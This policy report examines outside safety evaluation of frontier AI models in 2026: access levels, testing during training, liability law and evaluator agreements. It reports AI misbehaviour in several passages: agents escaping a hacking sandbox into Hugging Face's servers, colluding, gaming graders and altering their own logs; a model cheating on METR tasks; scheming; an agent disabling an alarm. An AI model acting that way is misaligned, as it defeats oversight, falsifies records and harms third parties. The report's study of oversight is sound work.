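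An evaluator's access to a model can be black-box, grey-box or white-box. With black-box access, the evaluator can question the model and read its answers. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the model's internal workings, such as the probability it gives to each possible next word, and may let the evaluator train the model further on chosen data. White-box access gives a full view of the internal workings, so the evaluator can look for signs of an ability that questioning has not revealed.

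Charnock and colleagues then combine depth of access, information and time into three overall levels. Black-box access with minimal information might be enough for a minor update. Grey-box access with substantial information suits a model clearly more capable than the last. They would reserve white-box access with comprehensive information for step changes in ability, or for when the release decision depends on the external evaluator's result.

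Under this scheme, access still counts as black-box when the model's filters are switched off or the evaluator can read its reasoning. All the access in the table above therefore seems to be black-box, including SecureBio's and AISI's. Their access was still valuable, because an evaluator who gets only refusals can't tell whether a model has a dangerous ability. But developers have not given outsiders the access that Charnock and colleagues would want if the release decision depended on these tests.

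Evaluators now get more time with models, though they started with little. AISI and Apollo Research had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. METR had ten working days in September 2026, half the 20 that the EU's code considers appropriate for most evaluations. SecureBio's 15 days came closer, but only the last week was with the versions that OpenAI meant to launch. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* says that METR, Apollo and the US government's institute all lack the time and access for rigorous tests.

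Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that longer access has a drawback, because a model can change a great deal in 20 working days and an evaluator who starts early may test a different version from the one the company sells. METR's findings on Mythos 5.2, for example, describe a version from nearly seven weeks before release.

The information that companies give outside evaluators has grown faster than the time they allow them. For Mythos 5 in June, METR (2026) ran 38 of its hardest software tasks and had only a little information from Anthropic. The model did so well that METR could not establish an upper limit on its abilities and concluded that it would need harder tasks. By September, METR was relying mainly on information from Anthropic, including the 212 benchmark scores, and supplemented it with a few tests of its own. This is the reverse of what bureau-shaping predicts, since the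 company did the routine testing and METR spent its time interpreting the results.

### Testing before the model is finished

Most outside tests examine a finished or nearly finished model, and Apollo Research thinks this may come too late to catch scheming, in which a model pursues its own aims and hides them from its developer. According to Apollo Research's *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026), a test of the final model will miss scheming if the model is good at choosing when to misbehave and its developers can't understand its reasoning well enough to predict what it would do in other situations. A model might show worrying tendencies halfway through training, before it is good at hiding them, and show nothing by the end.

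Apollo therefore wants outsiders to examine the training itself. They would test intermediate versions of the model, which a developer could arrange almost immediately by running the outsiders' tests on its own computers. They would also inspect the training data and the rewards that shaped the model, and review the developer's decisions during training. Apollo thinks reviewing these decisions would put fewer trade secrets at risk than inspecting the data. Suppose that each time a company notices alarming reasoning, it trains the model on more pleasant examples. Each correction may be sensible, but together they could teach the model to hide its reasoning, and an outsider who saw only the finished model would not know about the corrections.

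Unlike tests at the end, the proposed work would not delay the release, because outsiders could do it while training continued. Apollo admits that it is very uncertain whether scheming is easier to detect during training, and that developers know far more about their own training runs than an outsider could learn. Apollo also has an interest in the proposal, since it plans to do this kind of work itself, but its argument about incentives doesn't depend on that interest. A developer has good commercial reasons to fix a model that cheats on programming tasks, but much less reason to search for a fault that no customer will notice.

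AISI has similarly suggested that evaluators test at intervals, for example when a model in training overtakes the best existing one or when a company gives a released model new tools. Anthropic already tests several versions during training and reviews its training data for signs of trouble. This work is demanding and consequential, and few people see it. Developers have kept nearly all of it, apart from the embedded programmes that began in the autumn.

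### Deciding what the results mean

Outside evaluators draw conclusions, but usually not the one that matters most to the developer, which is whether a model has crossed one of its thresholds. METR said its September evaluations were not intended to verify whether Claude complied with any of Anthropic's thresholds. It judged that Mythos 5.1 was probably unable to automate research projects lasting several weeks. Anthropic then decided that the model had not crossed its threshold for AI research, and cited METR's findings as consistent with its own.

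METR's deeper study of Anthropic estimated that AI was speeding up the company's research by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3. Anthropic had said in September that the sign it was looking for was a sustained doubling caused by AI, but in November it still decided that Mythos 5.2 did not cross the threshold. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) objects strongly to this decision. He agrees with Anthropic about biological weapons and thinks most of its decisions are good, but he calls the process "a function of vibes", in which the company gathers a lot of data and then decides whether it feels like enough.

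An estimate of 1.9 with a range up to 3 doesn't show that Anthropic was wrong. METR says that much of the evidence had several plausible readings, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were very unsure how to combine them. But a result this close to the threshold leaves a lot of discretion to whoever decides, and here that was Anthropic, which had a commercial interest in the model.

Anthropic also had the final say on smaller findings. Trajectory Labs reported 11 possible breaks in Fable 5.1's safeguards. Anthropic read the transcripts and concluded that one was permitted work on fixing a flaw. In the other ten, the testers had split an attack into requests that each looked harmless. Six of these produced no working attack, and the other four produced one only with the help of a weaker model. Anthropic expects that such models could do about as well without Fable. That may be right,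 but Anthropic could easily have checked by running the weaker models alone on the same tasks.

An evaluator's judgement can greatly change a result before the developer sees it. According to OpenAI's playbook, METR first estimated that GPT-5.4 could complete tasks that take a person about 13 hours. METR's staff then read the records and found that the model had cheated on some of the tasks. Without the successes the model got by cheating, the estimate was about 6 hours. Running the test was easier than checking the results, and a contractor paid only to run it could have reported 13 hours.

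### Release and publication

Anthropic says outsiders' input contributes to its launch decisions. The clearest recent case of an outside finding changing a model comes from OpenAI. SecureBio received GPT-6.2 Astra on 26 October and reported its first findings four days later. With the external filters off, an early version rarely refused requests for help evading DNA screening. OpenAI supplied a new version, which refused every such request. SecureBio delivered its final report on 13 November, and OpenAI released the model on 17 November.

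Within three weeks, SecureBio improved a safeguard that OpenAI's own staff had either missed or not yet fixed. This changed the product but not the decision to sell it. OpenAI also assigned the model's risk ratings. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026), it rated the model Critical for hacking and High for AI self-improvement and for biological and chemical weapons. Two weeks after the release, AISI reported that the model had solved AISI's hardest hacking exercise, a simulated network in which nobody had deliberately planted a way in. OpenAI had already acknowledged this kind of danger in its rating.

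Control over publication is more divided. METR wrote the first draft of its summaries for Anthropic's system cards, Anthropic could review and edit them, and METR approved the final text. SecureBio and AISI published separately, but two weeks after customers began using GPT-6.2 Astra.

### Has in-house testing shrunk?

The available evidence mostly suggests that developers have expanded their own testing as outside testing has grown, which would be surprising if they were shedding this work. In July, Anthropic added two new hacking benchmarks for Claude Opus 5 and also reported AISI's tests. For Mythos 5.1, its own science fellows joined the biological red teaming for the first time. It also added seven tasks to its automated attacker after removing two that no longer worked, and replaced an older test of political manipulation with a broader set of sixteen scenarios.

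Anthropic left its automated tests of AI research skill out for Mythos 5.1, while METR ran automated tests of the same general kind, including a contest to train a small language model quickly. This is the closest thing to a task moving from the company to an outsider. But Anthropic dropped its tests because they had become too easy to be very informative, with recent models beating the best human scores on many of them. It now relies more on CoBench and on its staff's daily experience of using the model.

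The number of tests a company runs is weak evidence of how many testers it has, because automation lets fewer people run more tests. OpenAI disbanded its Superalignment team in 2024, but that is also weak evidence of how many people test current systems, because the team researched how to control future ones. Apollo has the impression that the staff who work on alignment during a model's development are rushed and short of resources. If so, developers may have too few testers, and could hire outsiders for that reason without wanting to get rid of the work.

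Staff hours would better show whether outsiders are doing a growing share of the work. Anthropic published a figure of about 74 hours for Trajectory Labs, but the comparison would also require a figure for its own red teamers, with both updated at each release.

### Policy kept, and most of the delivery too

Anthropic and OpenAI have kept the tasks that the bureau-shaping model calls policy. They choose the risks, set the thresholds, and decide whether an AI model has crossed them and whether to release it. This fits the bureau-shaping model but is weak evidence for it, because under almost any theory a company would keep the decisions that determine what it can sell.

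The bureau-shaping model's more distinctive prediction is that organisations hand delivery work to others, but AI developers still run most of their own tests. The work they share with outsiders is often more interesting than what they keep. Tasks such as writing a virology exam or judging whether AI is speeding up research would suit Dunleavy's senior official much better than running thousands of harmful-request tests in seven languages, which Anthropic does itself. Repeated red teaming under contract fits the prediction best, but it is a small part of safety evaluation, and Anthropic does similar work in-house.

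Outside evaluators now resemble a government's expert advisory committee more than an executive agency. Such a committee can study a question closely and advise the department, but the department runs the service and makes the decision. Evaluators also depend on the companies' records, as the committee depends on the department's. A British benefits agency could keep paying claimants however small its ministry became, but METR would have lost the main evidence for its September assessment of Mythos 5.1 if Anthropic had closed its own testing teams last summer.

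## Who answers for a failure once an outside evaluator has tested the model?

Anthropic has said that it remains responsible for the safety of its models even when it embeds outside evaluators. In October, it added that it wants to be "publicly accountable" for its decisions. But the public will have to rely on evaluators' reports on confidential evidence, so it can criticise a release decision only on the points those reports cover.

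OpenAI made its clearest statement on responsibility after an accident in July 2026, when its AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI conceded that the incident "should never have occurred" and wrote that companies that build AI systems will have to keep them under meaningful human control.

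Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has supported embedded evaluation. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, cites one of his posts among company leaders' calls for it. The letter also calls for evaluators to examine serious incidents as well as models. But calling for evaluators does not settle who is accountable if one of them misses a danger. Anthropic's statement is by far the plainest of the three.

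None of these statements binds a court. An injured person's lawyer could quote Anthropic's words against the company, but the court would decide the case under the general law of negligence and product liability.

### What hiring a contractor does to liability

In British and American law, an employer normally has to pay for harm that its employees carelessly cause at work, but a client does not normally have to pay for harm caused by an independent contractor, who decides how to do the job. If a roofer drops a tile on a passer-by, the passer-by can sue the roofer but usually not the homeowner. Stanciuc reports that Anthropic pays Accenture for its evaluations, and the same rule would probably apply to that arrangement.

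Clients can still be liable for their own carelessness, for example if they hire an obviously incompetent contractor or fail to mention a known danger. Some duties are also non-delegable, which means that the client has to answer for the work if a contractor does it badly. In Maloney v. Rath (1968), a driver's brakes failed because a mechanic had repaired them carelessly. She had no reason to suspect this, but the California Supreme Court held that she could not delegate the duty to keep her brakes in order. American courts often treat inherently dangerous work the same way.

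An earlier Californian case is closer to outsourced safety testing. In Vandermark v. Ford Motor Company (1964), Ford had left the final inspection and adjustment of its cars to its dealers. The court held that Ford could not escape liability for a defective car by arguing that a dealer might have caused the defect. The court was applying product liability, under which a manufacturer can be liable for a defect even if it was not careless. It is less certain that courts will treat an AI model as a product in this sense.

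The contractor rule matters less to an AI developer than it may seem, because the developer itself decides to release the model. Someone harmed by the model can argue that this decision was careless. The evaluator's report then becomes evidence of how carefully the developer decided. It helps the developer if the evaluator found no problems, and the person suing if the developer ignored a warning in it.

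Under this rule, outsourcing is more likely to shift liability for accidents during testing than for accidents after release. Suppose a contractor is testing a model's hacking ability with the safeguards off, and the model gets out of the test system and damages a stranger's computers. The stranger would sue the contractor first, and the developer could say that securing the test was the contractor's job. A court might still find the developer liable because the work was inherently dangerous or because the developer had not warned the contractor what the model could do. But the stranger would have to establish one of these grounds, which would be unnecessary if the developer's own staff had run the test.

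An evaluator can also be liable to people it has never dealt with. In Hanberry v. Hearst Corporation (1969), a woman slipped in new shoes that carried *Good Housekeeping* magazine's seal of approval. A California appeal court allowed her to sue the magazine's publisher for negligently endorsing the shoes. An evaluator that reports only to the developer would be harder to sue on this basis, because nobody outside has relied on its word. Publishing its findings makes an evaluator more useful to the public but exposes it to more lawsuits.

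### One lawsuit under different laws

Suppose a warehouse uses an AI agent to run its cold store. Before releasing the agent, the developer paid an outside evaluator to test whether it stays within safety limits. The evaluator found no serious problem but noted that its tests covered only tasks shorter than a day. Over a long weekend, the agent switches off an alarm to finish a task, and $2 million of vaccines spoil. The vaccines belong to a chain of clinics that has no contract with the developer or the evaluator. The chain sues both for negligence.

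Under ordinary negligence law, the clinics have to prove that the developer did not take reasonable care. The developer would cite the evaluation as evidence that it had hired a respected outsider, and the clinics would cite it as evidence that the developer knew nobody had tested long tasks. Kalkar and colleagues argue that an evaluator's finding should apply only to the version, uses and conditions that the evaluator examined. A court that took this view would give the developer little credit for the evaluation, because the accident happened during a kind of task the evaluator had not tested.

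An early draft of California's SB 813 would have helped the developer more. The bill history in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) shows that the draft let the state's Attorney General approve private bodies to certify AI models. If a model was certified when an accident happened, the court would presume that its developer had taken reasonable care unless the injured person rebutted that presumption. The presumption covered suits for personal injury and property damage, so the developer in the warehouse case could have relied on it.

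Such a presumption changes little on paper, because people who sue for negligence already have to prove it. It would probably matter most before trial. The developer could ask the judge to end the case unless the clinics produced evidence to rebut the presumption. Most of that evidence would be in the developer's files, so many claimants would settle for less or not sue.

A presumption of this kind also affects how much a developer gains from making its model safer. A developer's expected bill for accidents is

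*a × w × D*

where *a* is the chance of an accident, *w* is the chance that the victims win in court, and *D* is the damages. Suppose that damages would be $200 million, that victims normally have a 60% chance of winning, and that the presumption cuts this to 30%. Better testing could reduce the chance of an accident from 5% to 4%.

| | Without the presumption | With the presumption |
|---|---:|---:|
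| Expected bill at a 5% chance of an accident | $6.0 million | $3.0 million |
| Expected bill at a 4% chance of an accident | $4.8 million | $2.4 million |
| Saving from better testing | $1.2 million | $0.6 million |

With these invented numbers, the certificate is worth $3 million to the developer even if the certifier's tests did not make the model safer. The presumption also halves what the developer saves by testing better. Supporters could reply that a strict certifier would refuse a certificate to a developer that had not done the better testing, and the draft did require certifiers to withdraw certificates from models that fell short. The presumption's effect therefore depends on how strict the certifiers are, and a developer that can choose its certifier has a financial reason to prefer a lenient one.

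California's legislators dropped the presumption. The law that the governor signed on 9 September 2026, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), makes an audit "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a suit over harm from an AI system. Read literally, the clause makes the fact of an audit relevant, whatever the auditor found. But a court would hardly consider that fact without the findings, so the clinics could use the auditor's remark about long tasks as easily as the developer could use the absence of serious problems.

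The clause covers only audits that follow a standard identified under the new law, and the responsible state agency has until January 2028 to identify standards. Until then, audits will count only under the ordinary rules of evidence. Under the law, failing to meet a standard does not by itself make anyone liable, so the clinics could not win merely by showing that the developer had skipped an audit, although they could argue that a careful developer would have had one.

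The Californian law does make evaluators answerable to a state agency. The agency must write procedures for suspending or removing an evaluator's official status, and must consider misleading audit reports, poor record-keeping and conflicts of interest. If the evaluator in the warehouse case had official status and had hidden a bad result, it could lose that status even if the clinics never sued.

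The Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026) names Fathom, an advocacy group for independent verification, as the official source of the Californian bill. Fathom also welcomed Connecticut's HB 5222, which passed in May and sets up a voluntary pilot in which up to five approved bodies will check AI products against safety standards set by the state. The law reportedly offers verified companies "evidentiary support" in civil cases. If that lets a company show its verification to a jury, the law would affect the warehouse case much as California's bill would. The clinics could still argue that the verifier had checked the wrong thing. An official analysis for the Connecticut General Assembly (2026) of a related bill, SB 5, describes the aim of a similar pilot as compliance with state laws on AI and data privacy, and a product that complies with privacy law could still cause a failure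 like the one in the warehouse.

Connecticut's legislators had also considered a stronger protection. Another analysis for the Connecticut General Assembly (2026) describes a "safe harbor" in an earlier version of SB 5. AI users who followed approved guidelines would have gained some protection under the state's data privacy and unfair trade practices laws, and a chance to correct violations. The safe harbor would not have stopped the clinics' suit, which is for negligence.

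The federal Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, published in June 2026, is still a discussion draft. According to Kalkar and colleagues, it would have evaluators licensed mainly by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation assess frontier models for catastrophic risk. It would reportedly shield those evaluators from most lawsuits. The clinics would probably lose their case against a licensed evaluator but could continue against the developer. Suppose a court would otherwise have assigned 80% of the blame ($1.6 million) to the developer and 20% ($400,000) to the evaluator. Depending on the state's rules for dividing damages, either the developer would also have to pay the evaluator's share or the clinics would go without the $400,000.

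There is a reasonable case for shielding evaluators from lawsuits. One accident with a model that earned its developer billions could bankrupt a small evaluator, and without protection only firms as large as Accenture might accept the risk. Evaluators who fear lawsuits may also write vaguer reports. But an evaluator that nobody can sue has less reason to look hard for problems, which matters most if it also hopes for another contract from the developer.

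### The Hugging Face incident

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face while OpenAI was testing how well several models could hack. OpenAI ran the tests itself, in a system meant to keep the models off the internet. A research model that only OpenAI used was most responsible, though agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol played a smaller part. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July, and OpenAI announced its involvement five days later.

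OpenAI mostly blamed its own precautions. It had run the tests without the safeguards it uses for customers' versions of its models, and without its monitors that read a model's reasoning for signs of trouble. OpenAI later found that its current monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. An internal team had noticed some of the agents' forbidden activity in late May, but the leaders who dealt with a related security problem in early July did not realise its significance, and the tests resumed.

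These admissions would help someone suing OpenAI for negligence, who would have to show that it had failed to take a reasonable precaution. OpenAI has described several that it already had but did not use.

In its account, OpenAI does not cite any earlier outside test in its defence. METR has evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol, but outside tests before a release would not normally cover a research model that OpenAI never meant to release. Apollo Research argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the incident, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Apollo had an interest in saying this, but OpenAI's timeline supports it, since the agents were already communicating without permission during training in May.

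OpenAI could have blamed the makers of ExploitGym, the published set of hacking tasks it was using. Some of the tasks were unintentionally impossible, and the agents that began to cheat were usually working on one of these. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another came from that group. OpenAI asked METR to examine, as part of its investigation, whether the exercise had contributed to the agents' behaviour. It could have asked this either to shift blame or to find the cause. OpenAI then treated the problem as partly a fault in its own training, and is expanding training that rewards models for stopping safely when a task is broken.

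Others were less satisfied with OpenAI's explanation. Forlini pointed out in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026) that the company had still not disclosed everything. Mowshowitz (thezvi, 2026) complained in *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack* that OpenAI's report lacked self-reflection, especially about decision-making and safety culture.

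### What METR could investigate

OpenAI brought in METR to investigate, but the two agreed that METR would not assess how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, how good the company's own investigation was, or its plans to prevent a repeat. Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI's offices. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) lists the seven questions they had to answer: which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did and why, whether they hid it, how they worked together, and whether ExploitGym contributed.

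METR found that about 1,200 agents had communicated with one another when they were supposed to work separately. About 700 of them joined the attack, mostly to find out how the test was marked so that they could cheat on it. The agents identified the attack as outside their task but joined anyway, partly because they were generally inclined to help their peers. METR also found clear evidence in at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts that agents had altered the records of their own actions. The changes it found were small, but it could not rule out larger ones that were harder to detect. Altered records matter for accountability because investigators rely on them to find out what happened.

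The investigation covered events from 26 June to 13 July. OpenAI said it chose 26 June because that was when a model first gained administrator access to one of its internal systems. The period therefore excluded late May, when OpenAI's staff first noticed warning signs. OpenAI disclosed the May warning itself, which suggests it was not trying to hide its mistakes. But the public had only the company's explanation of why nobody acted on the warning, and METR had no mandate to check that explanation.

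METR wrote that it knew its report might discourage other companies from inviting investigators, and that this had influenced its judgement as it drafted, edited and redacted the report. It stood by its conclusions and praised OpenAI's openness. The company had planned a single two-day visit but invited the investigators back twice to answer their questions and supply data they had said was missing.

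In response, OpenAI quarantined the research model, paused part of the training of models intended for release, and was still holding back its largest planned training run in late August. It is also writing clearer rules on who must respond to a warning, who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it. After the most severe alerts, OpenAI expects staff to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. In its account, OpenAI names no individual as responsible. In October the company dismissed three safety researchers, one of them METR's technical contact during the investigation, for reasons that were still in dispute when Forlini (2026) wrote *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*.

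### Has accountability moved away from policy?

After the prison escapes of 1995, the agency chief who ran the prisons lost his job, while the minister who controlled policy kept his. In the Hugging Face incident, by contrast, OpenAI had both decided how to run the tests and run them itself, and it accepted most of the blame. Because no outsider ran these tests, the incident is only weak evidence of how a developer would behave if a model caused harm after an evaluator had approved it. OpenAI was more willing to spread the blame after the incidents in two outside testers' exercises.

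Accepting blame is only part of accountability, which also requires someone who can impose consequences. OpenAI decided for itself which training to pause and when to resume it. METR could publish its findings but could not order OpenAI to do anything. Hugging Face could sue and customers could leave, but neither could make OpenAI answer the questions it had excluded from METR's investigation, unless a lawsuit got far enough for a court to order the company to hand over its records. The developers still both set policy and answer for it, but their accountability is weak.

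The legal protections would have made little difference in this case. The presumption in California's early draft protected developers of certified models, and a research model that never left the company was unlikely to have a certificate. Immunity for evaluators would not have mattered either, because there was no evaluator to sue over the tests.

A shield would matter much more after an accident like the one in the warehouse. The early Californian presumption would have left the release decision with the developer while making it harder for victims to hold the developer responsible for it, which comes close to separating accountability from policy. Immunity for evaluators alone keeps the two together, since the developer remains the main party to sue. If a state adopted the presumption and Congress adopted the immunity, the clinics could be unable to sue the evaluator and have to sue a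 developer that the court presumed had been careful. Legislators could reduce this danger by withdrawing the presumption from any developer that withheld information from its evaluator or ignored a warning.

Embedded evaluators may make it harder to decide whom to blame, even without a change in the law. If METR's staff had worked inside OpenAI in May, they might have seen the same warning signs as the company's team. OpenAI could then have said, truthfully, that independent experts had seen the evidence too. People might unfairly blame evaluators who had no power to stop the tests, as Oexl's participants blamed powerless delegates. An embedded evaluator would therefore be wise to keep a dated record of every concern it raises and to secure the right to publish that record after an accident.

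## How much independence do the evaluation agreements of 2026 allow?

An embedded evaluator can publish its warnings after an accident only if the developer agreed to that beforehand. Evaluators and developers negotiated several such agreements in 2026. The evaluators gained far more access than before, and METR has already published a conclusion that casts doubt on Anthropic's public statements. The developers kept the power to choose their evaluators and to withhold much of the evidence.

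### From a pilot to a promise

METR ran the first large trial early in the year. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let it study the AI agents they used internally. METR had access to each company's most capable internal models and to some non-public information about how staff used them, according to its *Progress Report* (2026). METR concluded that the agents plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", in which agents run on their own without people knowing.

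METR wrote a private report for each company, and the company could then approve which non-public evidence appeared in the public version, according to backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*. This gave the companies a lot of control, but they seem to have used little of it. METR stated that the companies had removed nothing important to its conclusions, except in cases it had marked in the text. Publishing one report on four companies may have helped. A warning about AI companies in general harms each company less than a warning about that company alone, and a company that withdrew would have drawn attention to itself.

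No company had to act on the warning in METR's May report. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's servers during a hacking test. The incident differed somewhat from what METR had described, and OpenAI may have acted on other parts of the report. But OpenAI ran the test without the monitors it already had, so the warning had not led it to use them there.

In September, after the details of that incident became public, Dario Amodei promised in his essay "We Must Pace the Frontier" to embed evaluators at Anthropic. On 12 September, Sam Altman promised that independent evaluators would have "employee-like access" at OpenAI. Both companies also joined the White House accord, which commits them to much less. Under the accord, a company can keep its pledge to work with independent auditors or evaluators by continuing the kind of outside testing it already had.

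"Employee-like access" covers only one of the five respects in which an evaluator can be independent. Employees can usually read internal messages, look up another team's work and ask a colleague what went wrong. But they also sign confidentiality agreements, and the company chooses them, pays them and can dismiss them. An evaluator on the same terms as an employee would know a great deal but could not tell anyone outside the company, so the terms on publication matter as much as the access.

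### Anthropic's evaluators

Anthropic announced its agreement with Accenture on 18 September. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation capacity over five years. Anthropic also pays Accenture directly for the work, although, as Stanciuc reports, it said in the announcement that pooled or government funding would be better but was not yet available. Anthropic described access comparable to an employee's. Embedded evaluators would observe models during training, follow decisions about how to build and deploy them, and speak directly to staff. Anthropic left open how evaluators should report their findings.

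In October Anthropic published criteria for its evaluators, who should not depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture probably meets the financial criterion, since it takes in roughly $70 billion a year and could afford to lose the fees. Whether it meets the operational one is more doubtful, because Accenture is also Anthropic's customer and business partner, and a report that made other customers distrust Claude would hurt Accenture too.

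METR's arrangement with Anthropic is formally stronger. On 15 October Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a METR team employee-like access. *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026) reports that the team's six members can use internal tools and systems almost as freely as Anthropic's own risk assessment staff. Anthropic also gave them company computers and somewhere to work.

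Anthropic cannot veto the team's conclusions, a point that Boero (2026) put in the headline of *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*. But it kept the right to redact non-public information from the reports that METR published in November, which may let it remove the evidence for a conclusion. Anthropic did have a veto over the separate review that Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes wrote for METR in October, but did not use it.

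Anthropic also named SecureBio as an evaluator. SecureBio had already written some of the biology tests that Anthropic runs on its models, so it has a professional interest in Anthropic continuing to use them. Anthropic was in early talks with several other organisations, including Hugging Face.

### OpenAI's pilots

OpenAI published rules for outside assessors ten days after Altman's promise. According to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026), the rules name four areas for assessors to work on and seven principles to follow. One principle gives the company time to fix a problem before an assessor publishes it. Computer security researchers follow a similar custom, because a flaw is most dangerous when criminals learn of it before it is fixed. The delay makes less sense for a finding about a company's conduct, such as a broken promise, because nobody can exploit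 it.

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, dated 16 November, covers pilots with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Apollo is sending six people for four months to find out whether OpenAI's models could secretly work against their developers. They will examine whether training rewards such behaviour, whether tests can provoke it, whether it has happened in internal use, and whether it would be visible in a model's reasoning. For the first stage, OpenAI is providing selected models, including unreleased ones, along with training data, records of its interventions in training, and researchers who can explain them.

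Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but may not ask for removals simply because a finding is unfavourable. This is an improvement on the contract terms OpenAI published in 2025, which required assessors to get its written approval before publishing at all.

METR's first task at OpenAI is to look for misbehaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run so far. Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding successful attempts. OpenAI chose the run, but METR would decide what to look for in it and how. OpenAI has also preliminarily agreed to a second assessment, which would examine the systems that monitor its models.

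Transluce has the smallest of the pilots whose length is known. Starting in early December, its staff have six weeks of access to a handful of models, selected alignment tests, and many records from earlier training and testing. Transluce says this is not comparable to employee-level access. It takes no payment, but OpenAI covers computing costs and provides devices. OpenAI must approve each staff member and can screen them for security, confidentiality or conflict-of-interest problems.

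Transluce controls the text of its report, but OpenAI may request redactions and bars Transluce from publishing any results on models that only OpenAI uses. This ban is a serious restriction because the model most responsible for the Hugging Face break-in was an internal research model, and Transluce could not have published its results from testing such a model.

Goodfire's researchers will study the internal workings of models to help OpenAI monitor and correct its training runs, and will publish some of what they learn. Mowshowitz cites a report by *The Information* that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined because it thought it could do more good on its own. The refusal counts in Goodfire's favour, but OpenAI could make the offer again, and an offer of that size would be worth far more to Goodfire's owners than any evaluation fee.

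### The terms side by side

| Agreement | Appointment | Payment | Access | Publication | Effect of findings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR, Frontier Risk Report | Each company chose to take part | Unpaid | Top internal models and some non-public information | Companies approved the non-public evidence | Each company decided |
| Accenture at Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic pays | Comparable to an employee's | No standard yet for reporting | Anthropic decides |
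| METR at Anthropic | Anthropic | Unpaid, with free use of models | Six people, close to Anthropic's own risk staff | No veto over conclusions, but Anthropic may redact non-public information | Anthropic decides |
| Apollo at OpenAI | OpenAI | OpenAI offers to pay assessors, and some decline | Six people for four months, with selected models, data and staff | Two reports, with redactions and limits on using what staff say | OpenAI decides |
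| Goodfire at OpenAI | OpenAI | OpenAI offers to pay assessors, and some decline | Internal workings of models | Publishes findings as the work goes on | OpenAI's researchers use them to improve models |
| METR at OpenAI | OpenAI | Unpaid | Versions and records of the model from one large training run | OpenAI's rules allow it time to fix problems first | OpenAI decides |
| Transluce at OpenAI | OpenAI, which also approves the staff | Unpaid | A handful of models and selected tests for six weeks | Own report, with redactions and nothing on internal-only models | Full findings go to a board committee, and OpenAI decides |

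Every evaluator in the table fails the appointment test, because the developer chose it and can decline to renew the arrangement. Results on the payment test vary much more. METR and Transluce pass it in the narrow sense that they have no fee to lose, but their researchers would still lose access if the developer did not renew.

Transluce comes closest to having an effect, because its unredacted findings go to the Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's board. In 2024 OpenAI said this committee could delay a release over safety concerns. A bad report could therefore reach people who can overrule the managers, although nothing obliges them to.

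The most useful part of several agreements is the evaluators' right to disclose the limits on their work. Transluce will publish what extra access it requested, what OpenAI granted or refused, and how this affected its conclusions. Apollo can describe the conditions of its work and explain how redactions reduce what readers can check. METR could reveal whether Anthropic had removed anything and whether METR's findings depended on the removed material. Developers can still withhold facts under these terms, but it is harder for them to conceal that they have withheld something.

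Transluce can also appeal if it disagrees with OpenAI about access or redactions. It goes first to its contact at OpenAI, then to OpenAI's executives and the board committee, and it can go to the committee directly if that fails. The committee is independent of OpenAI's managers but is still part of the organisation that Transluce is assessing. The pilot also lasts only six weeks, so a dispute that takes three weeks to settle uses up half of it, even if Transluce wins.

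### What employees may say

Employees know things that a company's documents don't record, but OpenAI put unusual limits on how Apollo may use what OpenAI employees say. Apollo can publish information from a conversation only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently.

Suppose an engineer tells Apollo's team that someone switched off a monitor for a weekend to save money. Apollo asks OpenAI to attest to this, and can publish it if OpenAI does. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can search the monitor's records for a gap and publish the engineer's account if it finds one. If there are no such records, Apollo can report only that OpenAI declined to attest, and explain how that limits its conclusions.

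The rule has a sensible purpose, since the engineer may be mistaken or repeating gossip. But Apollo cannot ask for an attestation without revealing that somebody talked. If only three people knew about the monitor, OpenAI's managers could probably guess who it was.

OpenAI also keeps a list of employees pre-approved to talk to the evaluators. NPR reports that if anyone else approaches Apollo's team, the team must bring in OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that evaluators can ask to speak to people not on the list and that it has a process for confirming what evaluators learn informally. This helps an evaluator who already knows whom to ask, but not an employee who wants to raise a concern in confidence.

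Employees at OpenAI already had a reason to be careful. On 9 October the company announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". The Associated Press reported both accounts in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three broke its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The researchers dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said the company had told him the problem was how he communicated with METR, and he replied that talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three said they feared OpenAI's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

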